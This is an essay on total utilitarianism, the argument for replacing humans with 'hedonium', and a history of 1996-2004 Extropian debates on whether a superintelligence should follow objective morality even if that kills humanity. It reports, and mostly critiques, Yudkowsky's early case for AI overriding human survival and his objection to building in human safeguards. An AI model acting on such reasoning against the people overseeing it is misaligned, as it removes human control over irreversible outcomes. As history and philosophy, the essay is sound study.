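# Utilitronium and human survival: total utilitarianism in the thought about AI risk

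## The argument for replacing humanity with happier matter

Total utilitarianism is the moral view that we ought to bring about the largest possible sum of welfare across all lives, no matter whose they are. Welfare means how well a life goes for the one living it. If engineers learned to build minds that turn energy into welfare far more efficiently than human bodies do, the energy that keeps humans alive could do more good elsewhere. A total utilitarian would then seem bound to welcome humanity's replacement by happier successors. Philosophers argued over versions of this problem long before anyone expected such minds. Since the 1990s it has also troubled people who think about advanced AI and its dangers, because a fair number of them find utilitarianism attractive but also want humanity to survive.

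### The terms

Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* distinguishes two parts of total utilitarianism, a theory of which outcomes are better and a rule that the right act is the one with the best available outcome. The first part is the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total welfare. The online textbook article *Population Ethics* writes this total as N × Q, the number of people times their average welfare. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 both total 1,000, so they are equally good on this view. You can therefore improve the world by making people happier or by adding happy people.

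On person-affecting views, the value of an outcome depends on how it affects particular people, so adding people is not an improvement. The philosopher Jan Narveson put it this way: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If a couple has a happy child, the birth in itself makes the world better on the total view but not on a person-affecting view, since nobody would have been worse off if the child had never existed.

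The argument so far leaves open what welfare is. Hedonists, such as Jeremy Bentham, hold that it consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hedonism*). If two chemists feel the same joy at a discovery, but one has misread her instruments, hedonism implies that their lives are going equally well, at least until she finds out. Other theories count the satisfaction of preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship.

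Three more terms come from futurists. Computronium is matter arranged to perform the most computation, such as an asteroid rebuilt entirely as processors. Utilitronium is matter arranged to yield the most value per unit of resources, under whichever theory of value one assumes. If value consists of satisfied preferences, utilitronium might be a mass of minds with preferences that take very few resources to satisfy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives the example of a mind whose preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. Hedonium, also called orgasmium, is the hedonist's version of utilitronium. It is matter arranged to yield the most pleasure, such as computronium that runs one blissful experience over and over. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the word to a 2012 essay and notes that some writers use "utilitronium" for the same thing.

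### Five premises

Call the beings, usually machines, that would take over the future from biological humans "successors". The replacement argument then goes like this:

1. The value of an outcome is the total welfare in it.
2. Welfare does not depend on biology.
3. Some arrangements of matter would yield far more welfare per unit of energy than human beings do.
4. Human beings use energy and matter that someone could arrange in that way.
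5. We ought to bring about the most value we can.

So, once we are able to, we ought to replace human beings with those arrangements.

Premise 1 is harder to reject than it looks. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A pregnant woman learns that her fetus has a defect, which a harmless pill would cure. Another woman, not yet pregnant, learns that any child she conceives in the next three months will have the same defect, incurably, but that a child conceived later will not. If the first woman refuses the pill and the second refuses to wait, they seem to have done equal wrong. Yet the second woman's child has no complaint, because its life is worth living and waiting would have meant a different child. Anyone who still blames her is weighing the welfare of a child who exists against that of a child who might have existed instead. Singer regards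 this as a step towards accepting that one being can replace another.

The case supports choosing a happier life in place of another, which is most of what the replacement argument requires, at least for humans not yet born. It doesn't fully establish the total view, because either choice leads to one child. A person-affecting view can justify protecting people alive now, but it gives unborn humans no stronger claim to exist than unborn machines.

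Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, also favors replacing humanity if the successors would be happier, because that would raise the average. Its appeal is that it avoids Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", the total view's implication that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than any given population of very happy people.

Shulman and Bostrom explicitly assume premise 2, that a suitably built AI could be conscious. A hedonist relies heavily on this assumption, but someone who identifies welfare with satisfied preferences may need it less, since we can ascribe preferences to a system from its behavior without first settling whether it feels anything.

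Premise 3 is the argument's main empirical claim. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argues that biological life produces pleasure at a far lower density than technology could reach. The Sun emits vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, efficient hardware could run copies of animal nervous systems on much less energy, and a designer could then strip the software down to whatever produces the pleasure. If a substantial share of any galaxy's resources went to hedonium, human and animal life would be negligible in the hedonist's total.

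Shulman and Bostrom add several reasons to expect a large gap:

- **Speed.** Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.
- **Rationing.** Hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, and boredom and tolerance wear down most other rewards. A designer could loosen these limits.
- **Evolved pain.** A few moments in a fire can cost an animal all its future offspring, while no single meal has nearly as much at stake. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and engineered minds need not inherit the imbalance.

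These arguments are about what physics and engineering seem to allow. Nobody can measure welfare per watt, and the size of the gap is unknown.

Premise 4 is close to trivial, because bodies, farms and cities all use matter and energy. How little they use compared with the Sun's output matters more. A total utilitarian who already had the rest of the solar system would gain very little by taking the Earth too, but premise 5 makes no exception for small gains.

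### The arithmetic, with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented except the rough size of the world's population. Suppose a human body runs on about 100 watts, a good human year counts as 1 unit of welfare, and some device yields a thousand times as much welfare per watt. Eight billion people would then use 800 gigawatts to produce 8 billion units a year. The devices could produce the same amount on 0.8 gigawatts, or 8 trillion units a year on 800 gigawatts.

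The total utilitarian has to subtract the fear, grief and pain that the replacement would cause. If it made every person suffer enough to cancel fifty good years, each device would make up the loss in under three weeks, because it would produce 999 more units a year than the human it replaced.

The argument can hold even if the device is probably not conscious. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that it feels anything, its expected yield (the yield times its probability) is still 10 units, against the human's 1. The human comes out ahead only if the chance is below one in a thousand. These results depend on the made-up ratio. If the device were only ten times as efficient as a human, a one-in-a-hundred chance would give an expected yield of 0.1 units, far too little to justify the switch.

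### The utility monster and the broken receptacle

The same thought appears in two older objections to utilitarianism. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Ordinary people benefit less from each additional resource they receive, which is one reason utilitarians usually favour spreading resources around, but the monster's benefits don't diminish. A utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice everything to it, including ourselves, and Nozick considered that an embarrassment for the theory. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2021) explains that his own remedy was a "moral side constraint", a limit on what one may do to a person however much good would come of it.

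Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a utility monster. Its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as the best life we know of, and he compared the gap to the one between us and barely conscious "contented oysters". Barta replies that the monster only has to be possible to test a theory. *Negative Utility Monsters* adds that there may be a limit to how well off a single individual can be, and that the objection is forceful because it is absurd for one individual's interests to trump everyone else's.

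Neither reply is very effective against hedonium. Parfit himself saw that a large number of beings can have the same effect as extreme happiness in one, since the concept of a population sets no limit on its size. Trillions of moderately happy minds would outweigh humanity without any one of them being unimaginably happy, and they are not a single glutton opposed to everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and consider "monster" a potentially offensive word for them.

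The other objection is that utilitarians treat people as containers for welfare. Singer discusses it in relation to eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since without it there would be no pigs. The joke relies on a serious claim, that killing a happy animal does no harm overall if an equally happy one takes its place. Singer thinks that utilitarians who accept the total view must agree in principle. For them, sentient beings are like receptacles, and breaking one doesn't matter if its contents are transferred to another without spilling. (He warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure cannot exist apart from a conscious being.) He also recognizes that if the aim is to have as many happy beings as the planet can hold, we should eliminate almost all humans to make room for far larger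 numbers of small happy animals, such as mice. The argument for replacing humanity with machines has the same form.

Bader thinks the charge that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for happiness is sound against any utilitarian who wants happiness to exist because it makes the universe better, and not for the sake of those who will be happy. He quotes a jibe about philosophers who "deplore the situation where some happiness lacks a person". Chappell replies in *Value Receptacles* that a utilitarian can value each person's happiness separately, as good for that person.

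Singer did not want the argument to apply to persons. He reasoned that someone with plans and a wish to go on living loses something by dying that a new life does not make up for. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that if other people's preferences can outweigh mine, newly created preferences should be able to as well. Singer answered by treating every unsatisfied preference as a debt, which satisfaction merely cancels. Nobody then gains anything by creating new preferences in order to satisfy them, so there is no point in replacing one person with another. But since even the best life leaves some desires unmet, it also follows that it would have been better if none of us had ever existed. Singer conceded that this is a serious objection, and he eventually added a second kind of value that does not depend on preferences.

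### Better, obligatory, or worth keeping

Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the replaced world would be better, whether anyone ought to bring it about, and whether human survival matters for its own sake. Premises 1 to 4 address only the first, and premise 5 moves from the first to the second. You could accept premises 1 to 4, agree that a galaxy of hedonium would be better than a galaxy of people, and still deny that anyone may kill to create it, just as most people deny that a surgeon may cut up one healthy patient to save five.

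Singer describes a Peopled Universe, full of love, meaningful work and art, and a Happy Sheep Universe, where the only sentient beings are contented sheep. A hedonist has to prefer whichever has the greater surplus of pleasure. Someone who prefers the people even if the sheep have more pleasure must think that other things count, such as friendship or knowledge. But these goods don't give humans special standing, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, digital minds might exceed us in knowledge, friendship and moral virtue as well. Anyone who defends human survival for its own sake must claim that the continued existence of humans in particular has value, or admit to being partial to humans and defend that partiality.

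The puzzle also assumes that the successors have welfare. If machines that feel nothing wiped out humanity and filled the galaxy with factories, a hedonist who holds the total view would assign that future zero value and count it as an immense loss. A future could also have negative value. Shulman compares hedonium with "dolorium", matter optimised to produce pain, and expects the two to be equally efficient. A commenter, Gwern, objected that pain should be easier to produce because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. The reply in the same discussion was that evolution tied pain to damage, but artificial minds need not copy that link. If the two are equally efficient, the value of such a future depends on how much of each its makers choose to produce.

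Some transhumanists in the late 1990s saw no need to deny any of the five premises. Later responses disagree with the argument at different steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, stopped believing that premise 5 was a command that holds for every mind and that a machine could simply discover and obey. Bostrom, in his 2003 case for safety over speed, denies none of the premises, only that they are a reason to hurry. Critics of utilitronium reject premise 1 because they think things other than pleasure, or even other than welfare, have value. Those who appeal to moral uncertainty deny that anyone can be sure enough of premise 1 to act on it irreversibly. Bostrom's later proposal to keep one galaxy for humanity relaxes premise 5 from requiring the most value to requiring very nearly the most. The dispute over killing and replacing everyone is mainly about premise 5. Supporters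 of dividing resources with digital minds accept premise 4 but deny that it forces an all-or-nothing choice. People who expect little good from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not those its makers intended, doubt that premises 2 and 3 would be true of the successors we would actually get.

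## 1996–1999: obeying objective morality even if humanity dies

The Extropians were mostly libertarian transhumanists, meaning people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. They started an email list in 1991, and later in the decade Yudkowsky used it to work out how humans should regard machines smarter than themselves. Some in this circle were already comfortable with the idea that humans would not last. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, recalls that the roboticist Hans Moravec told an interviewer in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket".

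Yudkowsky's main interest was the Singularity, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's word for a point in history beyond which we can no longer predict what happens. He expected it to come with the first superintelligence, a mind far beyond human ability, which he called a "Power". In December 1996 he explained why he thought the Powers would be ethical. Most goals serve other goals. You cross the room to get a tissue, and you want the tissue to stop an itch. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would question every goal it had and look for one that needed no further justification. He called this goal the Meaning of Life and expected it to be the same for every observer. Since he couldn't work out what it was, he adopted an "Interim Meaning", to find the real one through the Singularity. If human lives had no objective meaning, he did not care, "ethically speaking", whether "we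 get ground up for spare atoms". But he believed that human lives did have meaning, so he expected us to survive.

He had lost that confidence by 7 September 1998. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but "no longer sure that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms". Even if humans posed no threat, "simple efficiency" might require it. He accepted that his work might lead to a painful death "for myself, for those I love, and for the entire human race". He wrote that all earlier generations had died too, and asked whether it was so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He added that his commitment to the Singularity stayed much the same whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%.

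Yudkowsky's principle was the same as in 1996, but his forecast had changed. In December 1998 he explained that he had been happy predicting ethical Powers until he admitted to himself that he "had no idea what 'ethical' meant". His appeal to efficiency is close to the fourth premise of the replacement argument, that someone could put our matter to better use, but he did not claim to know what the better use was.

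### A goal derived from logic alone

Yudkowsky told the list on 2 December 1998 that he did not trust the goals humans are born with. He argued that evolution gave us the wishes to survive and have fun because those wishes helped our genes, and that a person who puts survival first is "embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He wanted to derive a highest goal by logic, without assuming any values.

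He made two assumptions and gave them labels. LA1 was that moral questions have real answers, which do not depend on anyone's opinion. RA1 was that nobody yet knows them, or in his words, "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." He presented the argument as a chain of steps, but it is easier to check as a decision table:

| | Something objectively matters | Nothing objectively matters |
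|---|---|---|
| **Build a superintelligence** | It finds out what matters and acts on it | Nothing gained or lost |
| **Don't build one** | Humans go on guessing, and may destroy themselves first | Nothing gained or lost |

If nothing matters, building a superintelligence and leaving things to humans are worth the same, so that possibility can't affect the decision. If p is the probability that something objectively matters, and S and H are the values of building and not building in that case, the advantage of building is p × (S − H) + (1 − p) × 0. As long as S is greater than H, this is positive for any p above zero. So Yudkowsky didn't have to believe in objective morality to act on the argument. When Hal Finney, another list member, asked whether objective morality existed, Yudkowsky replied that the only honest answer was "I don't know".

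The argument then depends on whether S is greater than H. That requires a superintelligence to be better than humans at discovering what matters, and to act on what it discovers. RA1 is meant to stop humans from overruling the superintelligence. Someone who knows nothing about morality has no reason to withhold the decision from it, unlike someone who already knows that human survival matters.

Alejandro Dubrovsky asked how anyone could tell whether finding the meaning of life would be good or bad. Yudkowsky answered that it was "unqualifiedly good" for a superintelligence to find the truth and act on it, even if the truth was that life is bad, since "in either case, the correct value is served".

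The other column's "nothing gained or lost" is a poor description of the case where nothing matters objectively. Fabulich (1998) pointed out that many people lead lives they find meaningful without any objective morality. Even if nothing matters objectively, such people still stand to lose everything they care about when the machines arrive. Yudkowsky justified LA1 by saying that if it were false he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to behave as if it were true. That is consistent, but it gives no reason to anyone who wants something else.

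### Bostrom's replies

Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, joined the discussion on 4 December and attacked RA1 (Bostrom 1998). He argued that we may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but it doesn't follow that we know nothing about them. For example, he thought that probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. A week later he clarified that he was not claiming that ethics contains objective truths, only that if it does, we can be fairly confident that this is one. He argued that if we know even a few simple moral truths, we have to take them into account when deciding how soon and how hard to push for superintelligence.

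One of these might be that people now alive should get the chance to survive. Bostrom thought it would be good to create superintelligent posthumans, but also good if we got to become them ourselves. He felt "pretty sure" that we ought to postpone the Singularity by one year if that would dramatically increase everyone's chance of survival. He still hoped that people would upload, moving their minds onto computers, and he wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after more thought about what could go wrong.

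Yudkowsky replied three hours later that he had meant RA1 to rule out certainty, not probable beliefs. He was at least 90% sure that torturing people for fun is "not right". But he could imagine that intensity of experience is the ultimate good, or that the torturer's joy counts and the victim's pain does not. (He would still "cheerfully shoot" the torturer.)

This makes RA1 easier to believe but much less useful to him, because someone who is 90% confident that killing everybody is wrong can take that confidence into account when deciding what to do. Bostrom replied that his argument worked just as well with probabilities. Yudkowsky wondered whether it still contradicted his own, and concluded that the two of them were "basically in agreement". In fact they still disagreed, because probable moral knowledge gives humans some reason to look after their own survival before handing over control,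 and Yudkowsky continued to deny that.

Yudkowsky's stronger argument was that humans don't need to weigh their survival at all. He thought superintelligences (SIs) would see whether sparing us was moral, and that they would and should spare us only if it was. "Why not leave the moral obligations to the SIs," he asked, rather than impose our guesses on them? The only case this argument doesn't cover is a superintelligence that knows it ought to spare us and kills us anyway. Yudkowsky admitted that this would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out whether it would happen "short of trying it".

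Yudkowsky answered the question about a year's delay by saying that he did not morally care when the Singularity came, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so. The universe had already taken fifteen billion years, and the tradeoff between time and probability was "all in favor of probability". He was in a hurry only because he thought humanity might wipe itself out while it waited. He and Bostrom therefore agreed that a year matters little compared with the probability of success, and Bostrom would rank the two the same way in his 2003 case for safety over speed. But Yudkowsky would have counted a Singularity that killed everyone as a success if that was the right thing to do, and he expected delay to lower the odds of success.

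They also disagreed about whether it matters where our values come from. Bostrom granted that our wish to survive might be an arbitrary result of evolution, but he wrote that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too and are no less real. He added that "good" is a word in a human language, so it would be no surprise if its meaning had something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky, who feared that human morality was wrong as well as arbitrary, replied that people five hundred years ago could have defended a flat Earth in the same way. But those people could have tested their belief, whereas by Yudkowsky's own account, which Fabulich quoted back to him, "there is no way to experimentally test the value of any choice".

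Bostrom then considered a case that Yudkowsky had left out, that of a wicked superintelligence. He noted that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. A sufficiently intelligent mind would probably recognize good and bad, but whether it acted on that knowledge would depend on how moral it was. He therefore wanted designers to build "strong moral drives" into superintelligences, preferably linked to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

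On 6 December Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer" and asked Bostrom to define "human". He warned that an AI required to preserve humans under too rigid a definition might keep you alive for billions of years, forbid you to upload or even relieve your boredom, and leave you "endlessly screaming". He would prefer a quick death. He argued that any mistake in the initial values would either cancel out as the AI improved itself or grow without limit, and that nobody could know where a growing mistake would lead. He put the probability that imposed values could get us into paradise rather than extermination at 1%. He added that humans would have to give up enhancing their own intelligence or accept the same constraints, and that making such constraints last in people would cut the odds by another factor of 100. Both figures were guesses, given without any calculation.

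Bostrom had also written that, moral or not, we would want to make sure superintelligences were kind to us. Yudkowsky replied that it would be immoral, "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death". The comparison is bizarre, but it makes some sense if, as he believed, a superintelligence always does what is right. It would then be kind to humans whenever it ought to be, so building in kindness would make a difference only when kindness was wrong. But if a superintelligence might know what is right and not care, building in kindness could also save us when we ought to be saved.

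Bostrom replied the next day that even if it were slightly immoral to put a premium on human survival, we should do it "simply because we want to survive", and that he would not vote for a policy of engineering our own martyrdom. He also argued that a few humans who refused to upload might waste some resources, but only a small share of what the universe has, so we could be generous. He later returned to this idea in his proposal to keep one galaxy for humanity. Sparing these humans would also be a "moral insurance policy" in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

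The insurance argument is the best in the exchange because it works with Yudkowsky's own probabilities. Three days before Bostrom made it, Yudkowsky had told another list member, Paul Hughes, that he gave a 98% probability to the Singularity being good and 40% to human awareness being good, assuming there is any meaning at all. If there is a 40% chance that humans are valuable, and sparing them takes up a tiny share of the universe, killing them for their atoms is a bad bet.

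### Knowing what is right and doing it

Yudkowsky's argument required intelligence to bring moral motivation with it, and he had noticed in 1996 that it might not. He wrote in a post that year that the Powers' ethics depended on whether the Meaning of Life had the ability "to override built-in goals", but he didn't show that it did. He began his reply with "I hope not" when Bostrom warned that superintelligences might not be moral if we built them in the wrong way.

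To put this gap into the formula, let q be the probability that a superintelligence acts on what it knows to be right, let G be the value of the future if it does, and suppose that everything of value is lost if it doesn't. Then S is q × G, and building is better than leaving things to humans only if q × G is greater than H. The argument still works for any p, however unlikely objective morality is, but it now depends heavily on q, and Yudkowsky had no evidence about q. He could still say that H was low because humanity was likely to destroy itself, but that would be a claim about the risks of the next few decades, so he could no longer present the argument as pure logic.

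Fabulich doubted that the machine would even look for the right answer. Yudkowsky had noted that you use your present values to choose new ones, and he wanted to escape this by jumping out of the system. Fabulich replied that "just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent", and asked why the same rule wouldn't apply to a superintelligence. It would judge objective morality by the values it already had, and those might lead it away from the correct answer. Another member, Samael, said that, barring accidents, an AI won't want anything unless someone has given it a goal. Brown (1998) answered that Yudkowsky's AI would be able to create its own goals from its understanding of the world. But Fabulich's worry remained, because the AI would still have to prefer some of those goals to others.

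In January 1999 Yudkowsky suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI" (superintelligence). By this definition, whatever a superintelligence chooses is right, so calling its choice right gives no reason to obey it. Yudkowsky expected that superintelligences would either all make the same choice or at least agree that some choices were objectively wrong. His critics asked whether minds with different starting goals would agree even that far.

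His warning about badly specified values holds up much better. Whether or not morality is objective, people who write down a value such as human survival can't foresee everything a powerful system will do to promote it. Billy Brown, writing as a programmer, agreed with him. He argued that a fixed morality module in hundreds of thousands of lines of self-modifying code would eventually break, and that one able to change with the rest of the system would mutate unpredictably. Brown also thought a clever AI might notice that its makers were controlling its mind and object on moral grounds.

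Bostrom had two replies. He suggested safeguards, such as a clause letting humans and their descendants overrule the AI's other laws by democratic vote. In February 1999 he also proposed giving the superintelligence an explicit desire to interpret all its values as its human creators had intended them. Such a machine would understand that nobody who asked it to protect humans had eternal screaming in mind. This solves the problem of the overly rigid definition, at least for a machine clever enough to understand what people meant. But it doesn't explain how to build in the desire, and a mistake there could grow just as Yudkowsky feared. Brown was more worried about systems at or slightly above human level, which would come before any superintelligence.

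The warning also counts against Yudkowsky's own design. He wanted programmers to make the AI seek "correct answers, not a particular set of answers". But finding and obeying correct moral answers is itself a goal that someone has to specify without mistakes, and "correct" is no easier to define than "human", especially for someone who thinks nobody knows what the correct morality is.

### Deference, not yet utilitarianism

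In these posts Yudkowsky was willing to let humanity die for a moral truth he didn't know, whereas a total utilitarian would let it die for a larger sum of welfare. Both positions could lead to the same outcome, but Yudkowsky had not accepted the first premise of the replacement argument, that the value of an outcome is the total welfare in it. Accepting it with any confidence would have required him to give up RA1.

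Yudkowsky's favourite candidate for an objective morality was what he called, in telling Bostrom about it, the "hedonistic qualia chain". This was the hypothesis that felt pleasure and felt pain are "physically real" goals, one with positive value and the other with negative. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to be in pain.) Two years earlier he had considered that the Meaning of Life might be an experience such as pleasure, and had argued that its justification would then apply to everyone, even though experiences are private. If a superintelligence had confirmed the hypothesis and added up pleasure across all minds, it would have been a hedonistic total utilitarian, and Yudkowsky would have been committed to letting it turn us into hedonium. He was also committed to accepting whatever else it might have discovered, even something unrelated to anyone's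 welfare.

In February 1997 Yudkowsky wasn't sure that an objective morality already existed to be discovered. He could point to the universe and to conscious experience, but not to objective ethics, so he suspected that someone might have to engineer an objectively self-justifying goal.

He also didn't think that people should act like utilitarians in the meantime. He told Bostrom that for him "the ends cannot justify the means", and that any being short of superintelligence is bound by game theory, by which he meant the rules that let people cooperate. He conceded to Dubrovsky that anyone who behaves as if the Singularity overrules all other moral considerations is likely to end up in prison. He told Hughes that he had never proposed exterminating humanity himself, only accepting that extermination might be ethically correct and leaving such decisions to superintelligence. He also denied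 any responsibility for what an ethical superintelligence did, "even if I personally created the SI and successfully predicted the actions". That's hard to accept, because a person who builds a machine while correctly predicting that it will kill everyone has made a choice about whether everyone dies.

Yudkowsky (1999) still expressed this view in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, where he wrote that "our role in the cosmos is to become or create our successors". Between 2000 and 2004, he gave up the plan of making AI obey objective morality.

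### "At the mercy of posthuman Gods"

Other members cared less about whether the argument was valid than about whether they would survive. Hughes (1998) objected to Yudkowsky's statement that his allegiance was "to the Singularity first, humanity second". Hughes would choose survival over logic every time. He was happy to acquire a higher intelligence, but only if it transformed him rather than deleted him. When Yudkowsky dismissed the wish to survive as a product of evolution, Hughes answered that human logic also comes from evolved brains, so a goal derived by "pure logic" is no less arbitrary. This reply shows that Yudkowsky needed a better reason for discarding the wish to survive than its origin in evolution. It doesn't show that the logic is wrong, since evolved brains also do sound arithmetic.

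Hughes also asked whether Yudkowsky would let the Borg assimilate him if they arrived today. The Borg are cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb other species to perfect themselves, and by most technological measures they are more advanced than we are. If Yudkowsky would refuse, then being more advanced is not enough to earn obedience, and he would need a way to tell an ethical Power from one that is merely powerful.

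The most stubborn critic, who posted as den Otter, argued in September 1998 that the first superintelligences should be gradually enhanced humans, not AIs. Yudkowsky thought this would be far too slow. He wrote that brain enhancement would take at least a decade per round and would have to start in infancy to be really effective. Den Otter replied that they should be asking which path was safer, not which was easier, and weighing the chance of a worldwide disaster during the extra years against the chance that an AI would end our existence. By March 1999 den Otter preferred no Singularity at all to living "at the mercy of posthuman Gods". He would ignore objective morality if it required him to die.

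Brown accepted that humans could not permanently constrain an AI that rewrites itself, and asked why anyone should build one. As a compromise, he proposed a tool without full self-awareness that would pursue a single goal, stop when it had achieved it, and not modify its own code while running. Yudkowsky doubted that such a machine could be both intelligent enough to be useful and predictable enough to be safe. His main reason for building a self-rewriting AI was to finish it before nanotechnologists built molecular machines, which he expected to destroy the world as "grey goo", a mass of devices that copy themselves and consume everything. Brown had never found that scenario plausible, because he thought even simple nanotech devices would be enormously hard for humans to design.

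Yudkowsky did have an argument for people who only wanted to live, which he made to den Otter in March 1999. If AI Powers were hostile, he argued, Powers made from humans almost certainly would be too. Only the first human to become a Power would then survive, and nobody could have better than a one in a hundred chance of being that person. If AI Powers were friendly, they would upgrade everyone gently. So even an egoist should want an AI Power as soon as possible, "almost regardless" of the relative odds of hostility and benevolence.

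That conclusion holds only if the alternatives are nearly hopeless. If humanity could safely wait a few decades, den Otter could wait too, and use the time to improve his odds. Yudkowsky didn't think humanity could safely wait that long. In the post den Otter was answering, Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of making it, and his most realistic estimate was that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. No such war came, so humanity did have the time that Bostrom and den Otter wanted to use.

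## 2000–2004: why Yudkowsky gave up objective morality for Friendly AI

In January 2001 the Extropians were arguing about whether Yudkowsky cared what became of humanity. Jim Fehlinger had written that, for Yudkowsky, our ultimate fate did not matter as long as we lived long enough to create a superintelligence. Dale Johnstone replied that "humanity" must have meant human-ness, not the people then alive. On 16 January Yudkowsky thanked Johnstone for phrasing it perfectly. He added that he had changed several positions over the years, for example "moving my 'default assumption' from objective morality to Friendly AI". Friendly AI was his term for AI designed to be benevolent to humans.

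He said he had always believed that the Singularity should end the 150,000 deaths that occur every day, that it involves no conflict of interest with humanity, and that people should drop any part of human-ness that turns out to be a bad idea. But he had changed three other beliefs. He now thought that individuals would be able to opt out of the Singularity, that making a superintelligence friendly might take additional effort, and that the Singularity would come in 2008 instead of 2025.

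The point about additional effort matters most because in 1998 Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to do what was right without any help, and had told Bostrom that building in kindness to humans would be immoral. Fehlinger's summary was also closer than Johnstone's to the posts of that year, since Yudkowsky had accepted then that his work might kill everyone alive.

The change began before 2001. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled that he made a huge blunder about morality at sixteen and did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. He turned 21 in September 2000. That month he set aside a longer paper to write what he expected to be a small one on Friendly AI. The first version, which he announced on 18 April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, was more than twice as long as the rest of the original paper.

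Yudkowsky hadn't yet rejected objective morality. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a manifesto he revised the day after that announcement, he still thought that a superintelligence would probably be super-ethical, but he no longer knew whether that would make it kind. He hoped for "Apotheosis", endless growth for every human being, which he contrasted with "a sterile round of endless physical pleasures". He would choose Apotheosis if there was no ultimate good, but if there was one, he refused to hope for an Apotheosis that went against it.

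The manifesto also discusses a "Shiva-Singularity", in which superintelligence exterminates everyone. Yudkowsky thought that dying to create something better would be less pointless than dying of old age. He reasoned that if superintelligences were right to break us up for atoms, then "by hypothesis" we would agree once we understood the issues, and commit suicide. Three years later, he wanted a machine to find out whether we would agree before it acted.

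### A fallback for the case where nothing matters

Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in a series of posts in September 2008. He wrote them from memory, without checking what he had written at the time. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, which LessWrong (2008), the discussion site he founded, dates to 19 September, he warned that memory is fallible and said rereading his old writings would be too painful. He attributed his old argument to "Eliezer1997", though he was still making it to the Extropians in December 1998.

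As he told it in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the change began in 2000 with what looked like a minor flaw. His argument for building a superintelligence left out the possibility that nothing objectively matters. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed by an AI even in that case. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. Such people would have a reason to oppose his project and support one that respected their wishes, and he hated the idea of anyone fighting over the Singularity. So he began to work out a fallback morality, for an AI that found no objective one. (Fabulich had raised much the same objection in 1998, with little effect.)

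This small flaw breaks the argument that building is the better choice for every p above zero. In the 1998 formula for the advantage of building, p × (S − H) + (1 − p) × 0, the zero stood for the case where nothing objectively matters. If people's own wishes count in that case, the zero has to become S′ − H′, the difference that building makes by the standard of those wishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.1, that S − H is 1, and that S′ − H′ is −1 because an indifferent machine would kill everyone. The total is then 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, so nobody should build the machine.

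Yudkowsky thought his reasons for starting on the fallback mattered less than the work itself, which first made him think about how to write a morality into a machine. His manifesto supports this account, since he chose Apotheosis there for the case where there is no ultimate good. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another post in the series, he recalled shifting his beliefs gradually without ever saying "I was wrong before". This is a little harsh on his younger self, who had openly listed his reversals in January 2001, though he described them as changes of position, not mistakes. By 29 December 2004 he was writing on another mailing list, SL4, of having been "so mistaken earlier in my life about the inevitable benevolence of SIs".

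In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky traced the mistake to the word "should". He had thought it named something that would compel any mind that understood it, and had assumed, without noticing, that this was also what people mean by "right". But even if some argument could compel every possible mind to make paperclips, it would not follow that making them is right. A mind might also understand that torture is wrong without being moved by it. Bostrom had warned him about a wicked superintelligence of this kind.

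He had also thought of utility as a substance, with a meaningless life at zero. Only differences between outcomes affect a choice, so the calculation would come out the same if every outcome were worth 100. Since he believed he had proved that the meaningless case could be ignored, he saw no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously. He had answered the objection that an "ought" can only be derived from another "ought" by saying that morality, like consciousness and existence, was a mystery that humans couldn't solve and that probably required new physics. He later concluded that people can't plan around a gap in their own understanding, because what they don't understand might kill them.

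Yudkowsky also changed how he thought about intelligence. He wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that "smart was no longer a property, but an engine." He came to see a mind as a physical process that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and such a process can be very powerful whether or not those outcomes are good.

### A machine that can correct its makers' mistakes

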